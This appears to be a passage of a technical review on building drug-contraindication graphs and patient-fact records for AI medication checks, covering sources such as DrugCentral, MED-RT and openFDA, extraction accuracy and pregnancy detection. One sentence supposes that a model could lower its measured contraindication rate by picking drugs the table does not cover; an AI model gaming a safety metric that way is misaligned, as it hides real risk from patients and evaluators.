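PrimeKG's contraindications come from DrugCentral, a free online drug database. Halip, Avram and colleagues (2023) count 27,671 pairs of a drug and a contraindication in *Exploring DrugCentral*, involving 1,467 conditions. The database gives 1,206 of these conditions a code from SNOMED CT, a vocabulary that many hospitals use in patient records. Each pair names only the drug and the condition, but DrugCentral also stores the full text of American drug labels, where a reader can look up the details. PrimeKG has more pairs than DrugCentral, probably because its builders translated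 the conditions into another vocabulary, in which one condition can correspond to several diseases. Because PrimeKG copied its contraindications from DrugCentral, finding the same one in both does not confirm it.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs publishes MED-RT, a set of coded relations between drugs, diseases and drug classes. Its *Medication Reference Terminology (MED-RT) Documentation* (2018) describes four relations for contraindications. CI_with joins a drug's active ingredient to a disease. The other three concern a second drug taken at the same time, identified by its chemical class (CI_ChemClass), mechanism of action (CI_MoA) or effect on the body (CI_PE).

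These relations let an editor record an interaction without listing every drug involved. In MED-RT's notation, the conflict between losartan and aliskiren could be written as (losartan, CI_MoA, renin inhibition) and (aliskiren, has_MoA, renin inhibition). A program that combined the two triples would also flag losartan with any future drug that has the same mechanism. However, it would flag the combination for every patient, because neither triple can specify that the conflict applies to patients with diabetes.

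The US National Library of Medicine's statistics page, *MED-RT (Medication Reference Terminology)*, lists 11,322 contraindications with a disease, 1,916 with a chemical class, 454 with a mechanism and 274 with an effect. These figures are some years old and come from a version with 3,538 concepts. The Veterans Health Administration's *MEDRT Release Notes 2026.07.06* (2026) put the total at 3,695. Each relation is labelled only with the authority behind it, such as the FDA or MED-RT's own experts. MED-RT can hold conflicting relations from different authorities, so a hospital can choose which authority to follow, but the hospital cannot see the passage that supports a relation.

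DrugBank, a Canadian drug database, is a common source of interactions. It names the other drug in each interaction and describes the effect in a sentence. PrimeKG copies the links between drugs but not these descriptions. It has about 1.34 million interacting pairs among 7,957 drugs, so the average drug interacts with 336 others. Many of these interactions matter little to most patients, and a check that flagged all of them would be unusable, but PrimeKG gives a program no way to identify the dangerous ones.

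PrimeKG's builders also copied other facts about each drug from DrugBank and turned the numbers into sentences. For example, one sentence states that the half-life of prednisolone is 2.1–3.5 hours. This format suits a language model, but a program that needs the number has to extract it from the sentence.

South Korea's Drug Utilization Review (DUR) is a national programme that warns doctors and pharmacists about unsafe prescriptions. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (Bang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses three of DUR's lists, which are tables, to help a language model answer questions about drugs. Every entry includes the product, its ingredients, its manufacturer and a note that explains the danger. The list of forbidden combinations has only these fields. The list for children adds an age limit, such as 12 years for a drug that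 can fatally slow a child's breathing, and the list for pregnancy adds a grade.

Grade 1 is the stricter of the two pregnancy grades. Grade 2 gives doctors more room to use a drug when they have a clear clinical reason. One grade 2 entry, for Adone tablets, cites animal studies that found more stillbirths and lower survival among the young. A screening system could block grade 1 drugs and only warn about grade 2 drugs. Bang and colleagues treated both grades as contraindications, so their system did not distinguish between them.

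| Source | A contraindication joins the drug to | Other information in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeKG | a disease | none |
| DrugCentral | a medical condition | none |
| MED-RT | a disease, or a class, mechanism or effect of another drug | the authority behind it |
| Graph used by Lin and colleagues | a short text | sometimes a caution or ban, in the text |
| DUR, pregnancy | pregnancy | grade and reason |
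| DUR, children | an age limit | reason |
| DUR, combinations | another drug | reason |

None of these sources has all the fields in the losartan rules above, so a designer who wants severity, stage and exceptions must buy a more detailed database or go back to the drug labels for them.

### How labels describe pregnancy

American drug labels once gave the risk in pregnancy as a single letter, which was very easy to store. The FDA used five letters from 1979. A meant that good studies in women had found no risk, and B generally meant that animal studies had found none but good human studies were lacking. C covered drugs that had harmed animal fetuses and drugs that nobody had studied properly in animals or people. D meant there was evidence of harm to human fetuses, though the benefit might still justify the drug. X meant the risk clearly outweighed any benefit.

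A database can store an FDA pregnancy letter in one field, but the letters were a poor basis for a check. Losartan used to be a C in the first trimester and a D in the other two, so a program that blocked only X would have allowed it at 30 weeks. A program that also blocked D would have removed carbamazepine, which some women need to control epilepsy. Labetalol, which NICE suggests first for high blood pressure in pregnancy, was a C. So was losartan in early pregnancy, when NICE tells doctors to stop it.

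Many doctors read the FDA's pregnancy category letters as a scale of rising danger, although C could mean only that evidence was missing. The FDA decided in 2014 to abolish the letters, and since June 2015 labels for new drugs have described the risk in prose. The pregnancy section now summarizes the risk, advises doctors, describes the data and gives details of any registry that tracks pregnant women who take the drug. Many older labels have changed to this format too. A database that still relies on the letters has none for drugs approved since the change, and the FDA no longer updates the old ones.

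The prose is more useful to a doctor but much harder to turn into fields. The pregnancy section of the current American label for losartan describes harm to the fetus in the second and third trimesters, while the evidence about the first is less clear. The label instructs doctors to stop the drug. In the unusual case where a woman has no suitable alternative, the doctor should explain the danger and monitor the fetus with ultrasound. To store this, an editor needs several rules with different stages, severities and actions, and a way to mark the evidence on early pregnancy as uncertain.

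Software can also misread the numbers in these sections. American labels commonly state that 2–4% of pregnancies in the general population involve a major birth defect and that 15–20% end in miscarriage. These background rates help doctors judge a drug's added risk, but a program that searches the section for percentages could easily store them as the risk of the drug.

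## How the graph is filled and what is missing from it

Many of the facts in a drug safety graph come from the text of drug labels, and some are lost when that text is converted. In *SafeRx-Agent*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned American labels into a table of contraindications and counted the records they discarded at each step. They used the table to check drugs that a language model had proposed for hospital patients.

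### From American labels to a table

openFDA, the FDA's public data service, publishes the labels of prescription and over-the-counter drugs as files that a program can read. Wang and colleagues took the version of 4 March 2026 and kept three fields from each record: the substance, its code in RxNorm (a standard American list of drug names) and the text under "Contraindications". They then matched the drugs to ATC codes, which belong to a five-level World Health Organization classification that runs from body system down to single substance. They used the fourth level, where losartan shares a code with its close chemical relatives.

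| Step | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Merge all label files | – | 255,261 |
| Drop records without an RxNorm code | 193,958 | 61,303 |
| Drop records without contraindication text | 27,769 | 33,534 |
| Drop records with several RxNorm codes | 11,152 | 22,382 |
| Keep one record per code | 19,617 | 2,765 |
| Drop codes with no match in ATC | 629 | 2,136 |

The starting total is the sum of the records that Wang and colleagues report removing and keeping. Three quarters of these records had no RxNorm code. openFDA adds the codes by looking for exact matches on details such as the drug's name, so a misspelling can leave a record without one. A drug can stay in the table even if some of its records are removed. Many companies sell losartan, for example, each with its own label, and one label is enough to keep it in the table. A drug with few labels is more likely to disappear.

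The next step probably affects over-the-counter drugs most, because their labels put similar advice under the heading "Do not use". A program that looks only for the heading "Contraindications" misses this advice.

Wang and colleagues removed a third of the remaining records because these had several RxNorm codes and they could not be sure which code the text belonged to. According to openFDA, an RxNorm code covers a product's ingredients, strength and dose form together. Organon's label for Cozaar (losartan) covers tablets of 25, 50 and 100 mg, so it should have at least three codes, and this step would remove it. Losartan can still enter the table through a label for a single strength, such as one from a company that repackages tablets.

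This step causes more problems for combination products. Some tablets combine losartan with hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, and the step also discards any label that covers several strengths of such a tablet. ATC puts the combination in a different group from plain losartan, so the text for plain losartan does not fill the gap. Even when a combination has only one RxNorm code, a program that looks up its ingredients one by one finds two ATC groups, both wrong for the combination. A designer can check each ingredient separately, but any rule about the combination itself will still be missing.

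Most of the remaining records were duplicates, with several companies' labels sharing a code. For each code, Wang and colleagues kept the label with the longest contraindication text. The 2,136 codes left after the last step identify products rather than substances, so two strengths of the same tablet count twice. They have 4,434 links to ATC groups, about two each, because some substances have several ATC codes. Ibuprofen, for example, has one code as a painkilling tablet and another as a gel. Unless the program distinguishes between the two, it will also apply the tablet's contraindications to the gel.

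The finished table covers 400 of the 840 fourth-level groups in the researchers' taxonomy, or 48%. It probably covers a higher share of prescriptions, since common drugs have the most labels and some of the missing groups may contain no drug sold in the United States. But a group counts as covered if even one product in it has any contraindication text. Losartan's group could therefore count as covered even if the table omits the drug's danger to a fetus, which Organon puts in a boxed warning. Generic labels would not add the missing warning, because they closely follow the brand's.

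A program could read more of the label. openFDA's *Searchable Fields* lists separate fields for nursing mothers, labor and delivery, and many other topics. Reading them would recover some dangers but also bring in weaker warnings. The program would have to determine which warnings rule out a drug.

Each entry in the table also needs a diagnosis code, but the label has only prose. Wang and colleagues do not describe how they converted the prose to codes, and an example in their paper shows that the conversion can lose why a drug is given. The entry lists the drug group containing misoprostol as contraindicated for the code for a normal delivery. The American label for misoprostol has a warning against taking it during pregnancy to prevent stomach ulcers, but doctors also use the drug to induce labor and to treat bleeding after birth. A check based on this entry would flag the drug for all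 of these uses.

### How accurately software extracts facts

Wang and colleagues started from whole passages of text. A program that fills separate fields for age, dose or kidney function has to find each fact in the label. Zhu and colleagues tested how well language models do this for PharmGraph-Auditor, their system that combines tables with a graph. Their software splits a label at its headings and sends each section, such as dosage or interactions, to a model with instructions for that kind of section.

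The researchers compared the results with the 3,874 records a senior pharmacist had made by hand from 100 documents. Precision (P) is the share of extracted facts that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the pharmacist's facts that the software found. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, all facts | F1, tables | F1, graph |
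|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.6 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 81.1 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.5 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 89.4 |

Splitting the label helped GPT-4o find more of the facts. It found 48.6% of them when it read whole documents without a fixed list of fields, and 77.1% when it was given the fields and one worked example.

An F1 of 87% is good for research on text extraction but poor for a safety table. At Qwen3-32B's rates, the software would miss about 540 of the 3,874 facts, and one in eight of the facts it stored would be wrong. All three models did worse on the tables, which hold the contraindications and dose limits, than on the graph. If the software has an 85% chance of finding each contraindication, and its errors are independent, the chance that it finds all five contraindications for a drug with five is only 44%.

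F1 also weights every error equally, so a missing infusion rate counts as much as a missing pregnancy warning. Zhu and colleagues do not report a separate score for contraindications. Wrong facts are easier to correct than missing ones, because a pharmacist can compare a stored fact with the label passage stored beside it. Finding a fact that the software missed requires reading the whole label.

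These three models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer errors. Even so, a team that wants to use such software for a safety table should have pharmacists read a sample of complete labels and count the missed contraindications separately.

### Interactions from side-effect reports

Researchers can look for drug interactions in reports of side effects as well as in labels. For example, TWOSIDES, a database that Tatonetti and colleagues published in 2012, draws on the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports from doctors, patients and drug companies. According to *Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings*, TWOSIDES links 63,473 pairs of drugs with 1,318 side effects.

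TWOSIDES scores each link with a proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (share of reports on both drugs that mention the side effect) / (share of reports on one drug alone that mention it)

If 4% of the reports on patients who took losartan with ibuprofen mention kidney failure, compared with 2% of the reports on patients who took only one of the drugs, the ratio is 2. A high ratio suggests an interaction but does not prove one, because patients who take two drugs are often sicker than patients who take one, and their illness may have caused the kidney failure. Statistical corrections can reduce this problem but can't remove it when the reports leave out relevant facts about the patient. *Machine learning liver-injuring drug interactions with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* used TWOSIDES to test its own predictions and accepted a link as a real interaction only if its ratio was at least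 5.

Experts make curated lists by reading studies, case reports and labels and deciding which drug pairs belong. They usually add a severity and some advice for each pair. These lists can include an interaction before anybody has reported harm from it. For example, pharmacologists can predict the interaction between rifampin and the cancer drug abemaciclib from the enzyme involved. The FDA approved abemaciclib in 2017, but the versions of TWOSIDES in *Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings* end in 2009 and 2014, so neither can contain this interaction.

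Side-effect reports can reveal interactions nobody predicted, but their coverage is uneven because rarely used drugs produce few reports. *Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions* notes that TWOSIDES covers 645 drugs, while the FDA has approved well over 1,000. The 645 drugs form 207,690 possible pairs, and the database has an entry for about 31% of them. A pair without an entry may be harmless, or too few people may have taken the two drugs together.

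Wang and colleagues took their interaction data from TWOSIDES. They marked two ATC groups as interacting if the database had a record for at least one pair of drugs from them. By this standard, about 30% of the pairs that doctors had prescribed together in one hospital dataset were interactions. A patient on nine drugs has 36 pairs, so a check would raise about 11 flags. Most of these probably do not call for a change of treatment, since TWOSIDES links drug pairs with side effects of every kind, including mild ones.

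### How far reference works disagree

Curated lists avoid much of this noise, but they differ greatly from one another. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared the British National Formulary (BNF), the French medicines agency's Thesaurus and Micromedex, a commercial American database. The three resources together listed 121,351 interacting drug pairs, of which only 5.7% appeared in all three and 78% appeared in just one.

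The gap is partly due to the three sources covering different drugs. When the researchers looked only at the 690 ingredients common to all three, the share of pairs found in all three rose to 15.6%, but 56% still appeared in only one. The researchers collected the lists between 2018 and 2020, so some remaining differences may reflect updates. Interactions rated critical were more likely to appear in several sources.

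Severity ratings also differ between sources. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared three databases' ratings of the same 107 interactions. Micromedex rated 60.7% as major, Drugs.com 22.4% and Lexicomp 15.9%. A hospital that showed doctors only major interactions would show almost four times as many with Micromedex as with Lexicomp.

In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, three databases listed 1,684 potential interactions among the patients' drugs, but only 18.9% appeared in all three. Stockley's, a British reference work, rated 37.4% of its interactions as severe. MediQ listed more interactions but rated only 0.9% of them as severe. Stockley's still missed three of the ten that MediQ rated as severe, including amantadine with amitriptyline.

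Pregnancy advice may be even less consistent. *Assessment of the scope, completeness, and consistency of various drug information resources* used kappa to measure how well several sources agreed about COVID-19 drugs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.14 for the pregnancy category or recommendation, which was not clearly better than chance. Sources may agree better on older drugs, since doctors had to use COVID-19 drugs while the evidence was still new.

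Usage limits have the same problem. *Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity and Dose Adjustment Recommendations* measured agreement among four sources on whether to adjust doses for patients with kidney disease and found a kappa of 0.346. For neostigmine, a drug that strengthens muscle contractions, one source gave a precise adjustment, another said none was necessary, a third recommended an adjustment without specifying it, and the fourth gave no advice.

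A designer who combines several sources must decide how to handle disagreements between them. The three lists that Kontsioti and colleagues compared together contain 121,351 different interactions, many of them minor, but all three agree on only 6,970. Storing only those 6,970 would leave out some interactions that one source rates as dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to store any interaction that at least one source rates as critical, along with each source's rating.

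### Outdated labels

A correct entry can become wrong when a manufacturer changes the label. openFDA's *Drug Labeling Overview* lists weekly updates, but a table made from the files of 4 March 2026 does not include later changes. Organon's file for Cozaar, dated January 2026, is version 9 of the label. Not every new version changes a warning, but a program can detect that a label has changed only if the graph records which version each fact came from.

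openFDA makes this fairly easy. Each label has one identifier that stays the same across versions and another that is unique to each version. If the graph stores both, a program can compare them with the latest files and mark the facts from any changed label for review. Until somebody has reviewed them, the check can still use the old facts but should show that they may be out of date.

Even a new table can contain outdated text, because openFDA holds labels from many companies and some update theirs later than others. Wang and colleagues' method makes this more likely by keeping the longest contraindication text. In 2021, for example, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the contraindication in pregnancy from the labels of statins, which lower cholesterol. If one company had not yet done so, its text would probably be longer than the corrected versions, and the method would keep it. Keeping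 the newest text would be safer in this case, although a newer label can also lack information that an older one includes.

Changes to drug labels in one country may not reach another. *Discrepancies in listed adverse drug reactions in pharmaceutical product information* cites a study by Garbe and Andersohn, which found that German labels had fully adopted fewer than half of the contraindications added to American labels. A graph built from the German labels would have lacked the rest, even with daily updates. Some of the differences may be deliberate, since regulators can judge the same evidence differently.

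### Warnings that reflect missing evidence

A label may warn against a drug because it has harmed patients or because nobody has tested it in the group the warning covers. Lack of testing is a common reason in pregnancy, since drug trials usually exclude pregnant women. *Communicating medication risks in pregnancy* describes the evidence on medicine safety in pregnancy as still insufficient.

Regulators can treat such a gap differently, as losartan's labels show. Organon's American label states that nobody has studied the drug in patients with severe liver impairment, but it does not list the condition as a contraindication. The Irish regulator, HPRA, does, probably because of the same lack of studies. A check against a graph built from the Irish label would therefore reject losartan for these patients, while a check against one built from the American "Contraindications" section would not.

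An editor can store the reason for each warning. The warning about danger to a fetus in late pregnancy would be labeled "harm observed" and the liver warning "not studied", so a doctor could weigh them differently. Untreated high blood pressure or epilepsy can also harm a pregnant woman and her child, so a vague warning about an untested drug may lead her to stop a treatment she needs.

Specialist services can fill some of these gaps. *Communicating medication risks in pregnancy* points to UKTIS in Britain, Embryotox in Germany and Le CRAT in France, which publish assessments of individual drugs, often with alternatives. Related centers also follow up women who took a drug while pregnant and pool the results. The published assessments are more useful than a label that mentions only the lack of data, but someone still has to convert the prose into facts the graph can store.

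### When a missing entry counts as safe

A check's designers choose how it treats a missing entry. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats any fact that is not in its database as false. This works well for a list of airline passengers, because the airline has a record of everyone who has booked. Under the open-world assumption, the program treats a missing fact as unknown. This assumption fits drug safety data much better, because no graph contains every contraindication.

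Wang and colleagues treat missing entries as safe. When their table has no entry for a drug and a diagnosis, the pair adds nothing to the measured risk. They call this "safe-by-default" and point out that their contraindication rates are therefore lower bounds. The software applies the same rule when it checks a prescription. If it finds no conflict in its tables, it keeps every drug and skips the step in which a language model reviews the flags.

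The same gaps affect both the check and its evaluation. With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, the check reduced the measured contraindication rate to zero in one of the two hospital datasets, but this means only that the remaining drugs had no conflicts listed in the table. A model could even lower its measured rate by choosing drugs from groups the table does not cover.

The risk that remains after a clean result can be estimated. Let p be the share of recommendations that are unsafe and c the coverage, the share of real conflicts that the graph contains. If the matching is perfect and there are no false alarms, the share of unflagged recommendations that are unsafe is

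p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If 10% of recommendations are unsafe and the graph contains 80% of the conflicts, 2.2% of the unflagged recommendations are still unsafe. If the graph contains only 50% of the conflicts, 5.3% are. A drug that passes the check is less likely to be unsafe, but how much less depends on the graph's coverage, which designers rarely know.

Checking a second source provides only limited reassurance. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* compared Drugs.com and WebMD on 19,652 pairs of a heart drug and another drug. The two gave the same answer for 77.2% of the pairs, but 90.6% of those matching answers were "No interaction found". Both databases may give that answer because the pair is harmless or because neither has any information on it. When at least one reported an interaction, they agreed on its severity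 only 24% of the time.

The alternative is to return "unknown" when the graph lacks the information for a verdict. To do this, the graph must record what its editors have checked as well as the dangers they found. For losartan, it could state that a pharmacist reviewed the whole American label on a certain date. The software then has three possible results:

- It returns "conflict" if a stored rule matches the patient.
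- It returns "no conflict found" if no rule matches and an editor has reviewed the drug for this kind of risk.
- It returns "unknown" if no rule matches and nobody has reviewed the drug for it.

Neostigmine shows why the last two need to be separate. One of the four sources stated that patients with kidney disease need no change of dose, and another gave no advice. A graph that stored only dose reductions would have no entry in either case. If it also stored statements that no change is needed, the software could return "no conflict found" for the first source and "unknown" for the second.

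PharmGraph-Auditor does something similar when patient facts are missing. If a rule depends on kidney function and the prescription record doesn't include it, the system reports an "information gap" instead of guessing. But it reports a gap only when it has found a rule that needs the missing fact, so it won't report one if the rule itself is absent from the database.

Wang and colleagues' table has no contraindications for 440 of the 840 drug groups, so a check that used it would return "unknown" for every drug in those groups, and doctors might soon ignore the message. Designers can reduce the number of "unknown" results by having pharmacists review the most frequently prescribed drugs first. For drugs not yet reviewed, the software can retrieve the current label and show it to a pharmacist before the patient receives the drug.

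## Establishing the patient's facts

A contraindication check cannot flag losartan for a pregnant woman if the software has no data on her pregnancy, even if the graph contains every contraindication of the drug. The check can take facts about the patient from the conversation or from her health record, and each may lack facts that the other contains. For example, she may mention her pregnancy in a chat weeks before a doctor enters it in her record, and the record may contain a kidney test result she has never seen.

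Flashman (2026) reports in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* that patients now also paste parts of their records into chatbots, including diagnoses, test results and medication lists. A pasted list is probably more exact than memory, but it may be out of date, and the software cannot tell what the patient left out.

### What to store about each fact

For each fact, the software should keep the value, the person it concerns, who stated it and when. It also needs a status, which can be affirmed, denied or never asked. Suppose the pregnant woman with high blood pressure and bronchitis starts her chat on 2 March. The software might store these facts, among others:

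| Fact | Value | Person | Stated by | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | due 11 May | user | user | 2 March | affirmed |
| Bronchitis | type unknown | user | user | 2 March | affirmed |
| Diabetes | – | user | user | 2 March | denied |
| Creatinine clearance | – | user | – | – | never asked |

The table gives a due date because a stored "30 weeks" would be wrong a week later. From the due date, the software can work out the current week whenever it runs:

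week of pregnancy = 40 − (days until the due date) / 7

On 2 March the due date is 70 days away, so she is 30 weeks pregnant. On 30 March it is 42 days away, and she is 34 weeks pregnant.

The status column distinguishes a woman who has said she is not pregnant from one whom nobody has asked. Software that leaves the field blank in both cases will treat them alike. The answer also becomes less reliable over time, since a woman who was not pregnant in March may be pregnant in June.

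When two statements about a patient conflict, their sources and dates help the software choose between them. If a patient writes that she gave birth last week, her statement is more reliable than a record that still lists her as pregnant. For kidney function, a recent blood test is more reliable than her memory.

Some systems have had no place to record such facts. *Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Opioid Prescriptions for Dental Extractions* describes a tool that reads patient data through FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. The version of FHIR it used had no field for pregnancy status, so the developers had to add one.

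### Sentences that software misreads

GAP uses a language model to fill in patient facts from the dialogue. A simpler program might only search for words such as "pregnant", and the next table shows the errors this can cause.

| The user writes | A word search stores | The correct entry |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not pregnant." | pregnant | pregnancy denied |
| "My mother had kidney failure." | kidney failure | a relative's illness |
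| "My wife is pregnant and I need something for my blood pressure." | pregnant | the user's wife is pregnant |
| "My wife is pregnant. Can she take losartan?" | pregnant | the patient is the wife, and she is pregnant |
| "I took labetalol when I was pregnant with my son." | pregnant, takes labetalol | past pregnancy, past medicine |
| "My period is three weeks late." | nothing | possible pregnancy, not confirmed |

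The two sentences about a wife begin with the same words, but her pregnancy matters to the check only in the sentence where she would take the drug. A current language model would probably read all six sentences correctly. Errors are more likely in a long medical note, where the relevant sentence may be hard to find or the model may have to infer a disease from a test result.

In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models on 380 hospital notes, most of them more than 1,000 words long. For each note, they asked a model whether the patient had each of 29 conditions, such as kidney failure or diabetes, and compared the answers with labels made by a medical student or a junior doctor. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 66.7% of the conditions, and 78.8% of those it reported were correct. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from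 Meta, found more of the conditions (75.6%), but a smaller share of those it reported were correct (69.7%).

All 46 models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the person who labeled the note. The overall scores do not separate mistakes about negation or relatives from other mistakes. Pregnancy was not among the 29 conditions.

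Mukherjee and colleagues also had the models quote evidence from the note, and used a program to check whether the quoted words appeared in it. A contraindication check could do the same and store each quote with the fact it supports. This would catch invented quotes, though a model can still misread a genuine sentence.

Hand-written patterns can work well when people describe a pregnancy in familiar phrases. *Pregex* describes patterns for finding Twitter users who report that they are pregnant. Of 4,017 matching tweets that people checked, 96% reported a current pregnancy, and the program extracted the right dates from 99% of those. In a safety check, missing a pregnancy is more dangerous than wrongly reporting one, but this sample cannot show how many pregnant users the patterns missed because it contains only matching tweets.

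### Pregnancies missing from the record

A health record may not list a pregnancy because nobody knows about it yet. Doctors count the weeks of pregnancy from the first day of the last period, so a woman is already counted as about four weeks pregnant when she misses her next period.

Even when a woman knows she is pregnant, her medical record may not show it. Houben, Swart and colleagues (2023), in *GPs’ awareness of pregnancy*, measured how often pregnancies appeared in the records of Dutch general practitioners (GPs). Midwives lead the care of pregnant women in the Netherlands, but GPs write most of the women's prescriptions, and the two groups' computer systems are not automatically linked. The researchers took 140,976 pregnancies from a national registry, all in women who gave birth between 2004 and 2020, and searched the GPs' records for signs of each one. The table gives the percentage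 of pregnancies with each kind of entry.

| Entry in the GP's record | All years | 2004 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign of pregnancy, including free text | 70 | 50 | 77 |
| A coded diagnosis of pregnancy | 48 | 28 | 63 |
| Pregnancy entered as a contraindication | 13 | 0 | 22 |

The last row matters most for a drug check, because the Dutch systems warn about a drug only if the GP has also entered the pregnancy in a separate table of contraindications. The software therefore could not have given a warning in most of these pregnancies, even when the GP had already coded the diagnosis. GPs also entered some codes late, and only 37% of all the pregnancies had a code by the end of the first trimester.

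In 4,489 of the pregnancies, the GP prescribed a drug that can cause birth defects and that the woman should have avoided, at least for a time. When the GP first prescribed it, the record contained a coded diagnosis of pregnancy in 13% of these cases and any sign of pregnancy in 26%. Many of the other women probably did not yet know they were pregnant, so better records would have prevented only some of these prescriptions. Some GPs may also have known about a pregnancy without recording it.

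Software can find more pregnancies by searching the whole medical record than by checking only the diagnosis codes. *Effective Privacy Protection Strategies for Pregnancy and Gestation Information* tested this on 1,000 Chinese medical records, 623 of which contained information about pregnancy or childbirth. Searching the whole record identified 621 of them, while searching only diagnoses and marital history identified 457. The records included past as well as current pregnancies, so the result doesn't show how well the method would identify a woman who is pregnant now.

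A prescription often comes before the pregnancy, so the check should run again when a pregnancy is added to the record. MedicalDirector's prescribing software does this, according to its manual, *Drug-Pregnancy Checking*. When a doctor records a new pregnancy, the program checks every drug on the patient's current list and shows a warning for each one that conflicts. To continue a drug that the program lists in category X, the doctor has to type YES.

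### Pregnancies that have ended or never happened

Records can also show a pregnancy as current after it has ended. Campbell, Bhaskaran and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the optimal handling of uncertain pregnancy episodes*, examined 5.8 million pregnancies that an algorithm had identified in British GP records. For 16% of them, the records contained no outcome, such as a birth or miscarriage. Other evidence suggested that about three quarters of these were real pregnancies at the time. The outcome may be missing because, for example, a hospital did not report it to the GP or the woman moved to another practice.

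Some of the others may not have been current pregnancies. When a woman joins a new practice, the GP may enter a pregnancy from years ago, and the software gives it the current date by default. A GP may also use a code such as "pregnancy advice for patients with epilepsy" for a woman who is only planning to have a child.

A check that treats every pregnancy without a recorded end as current could withhold losartan from a woman whose child is already at school. Designers can prevent this by setting an expiry date, such as 42 weeks after the start of the pregnancy, which Campbell and colleagues used as the latest possible end. A woman who miscarried at 10 weeks would still be marked as pregnant for months unless someone asked her or updated the record.

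One trial of pregnancy alerts ended early, partly because its data wrongly identified some women as pregnant. Kaiser Permanente Colorado, an American health plan, built software that warned its pharmacists before they gave a pregnant woman a drug from the FDA's old category D or X. According to Ojeleye, Avery and colleagues (2013), in *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, 2.9% of the pregnant women in the alert group received such a drug, compared with 5.5% of those receiving usual care. But the software also flagged women who were not pregnant and drugs that were not contraindicated. Magid and Raebel (2024), in *Improving Drug Safety*, the final report on the plan's alerts, describe the false-alarm rate as unacceptable and the number of real errors as low.

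### Finding and dating a current pregnancy

Few methods for identifying pregnancies in health records suit a drug check. *Identifying pregnancies in routinely collected health data* (Mazzone, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies. In 29 of them, the method starts from an outcome such as a birth and works backwards to estimate when the pregnancy began. This works for research on past pregnancies, but a woman who is pregnant now has no outcome yet. Only four studies reported sensitivity, the share of real pregnancies that the method found.

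Strom and colleagues developed one of the two methods that work forwards. It looks for early signs, such as a positive pregnancy test or an order for prenatal vitamins or an ultrasound scan. They wanted to know whether records could support an alert about category X drugs, but concluded that the information on medicines was not good enough, as *Development of A Machine Learning Algorithm to Classify Drugs* notes.

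A check also needs the stage of the pregnancy, because some rules change with it. For instance, the FDA advises women to avoid ibuprofen and other NSAIDs from about week 20 unless a doctor recommends them. *Inferring pregnancy episodes and outcomes within a network of observational databases* (Matcho et al., 2018) describes an algorithm that estimates when a pregnancy started. In 90–97% of cases, its estimate was within seven days of the date chosen by reviewers who read the patients' electronic profiles.

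That agreement may overstate the algorithm's accuracy, since the reviewers also relied on electronic records. For some women, a fertility treatment provided a separate estimate of when the pregnancy began. In one American database, the algorithm came within two weeks of that estimate for only 73% of live births. A cautious check would therefore store a range of possible dates and apply a rule if it covers any date in that range. For example, the check should flag ibuprofen for a woman who could be anywhere from 18 to 22 weeks pregnant.

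### Kidney function, allergies and current medicines

Kidney function is usually an estimate. A laboratory measures creatinine, a waste product, in the blood, and a formula converts the result into a clearance in millilitres per minute. A common one is the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

Weight is in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. For women, the result is multiplied by 0.85. The 73-year-old man in the tramadol question would have a clearance of 52 if he weighed 75 kg and his creatinine was 1.34. If his creatinine rose to 2.4, his clearance would fall to 29 and he would need a lower dose.

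To use the formula, software needs the patient's current weight and a recent creatinine result in the right unit. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and 1.34 milligrams per decilitre is about 118 in that unit. The software should also record which measure of kidney function it has, because some labels set their limits by creatinine clearance and others by glomerular filtration rate, which laboratories estimate with different formulas.

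Kaiser Permanente Colorado also used laboratory results to warn pharmacists about patients with chronic kidney disease. Magid and Raebel counted patients as having the disease if their clearance was below 50 on at least two occasions three months apart. This rule prevents one odd result from triggering a warning, but it misses a patient whose kidneys failed last week.

The kidney alerts worked better than the pregnancy alerts. Ojeleye and colleagues report that 33% of the prescriptions covered by the trial were inappropriate in the alert group, compared with 49% under usual care. Magid and Raebel report a larger reduction of 53% for the whole program. At first, 32% of the alerts were false because the patient's clearance was above 51. The plan then gave each drug its own threshold, and a year later 0.5% were false.

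Allergy entries need a description of the reaction. A patient who writes "allergic to penicillin" may have had dangerous throat swelling or an upset stomach, and only the swelling is a good reason to rule out amoxicillin. An entry of "no known allergies" shows that somebody asked, which an empty allergy field does not.

Lists of current medicines are often incomplete because each organization records mainly what it prescribes or sells. *EMR-Documented Contraception for Patients Prescribed Medications With Adverse Perinatal Outcomes* notes that the records of one health system in Wisconsin leave out prescriptions from elsewhere unless patients report them. Ojeleye and colleagues report that British pharmacies' software usually has no connection to the GP's record. A pharmacy may have no list at all for a new patient.

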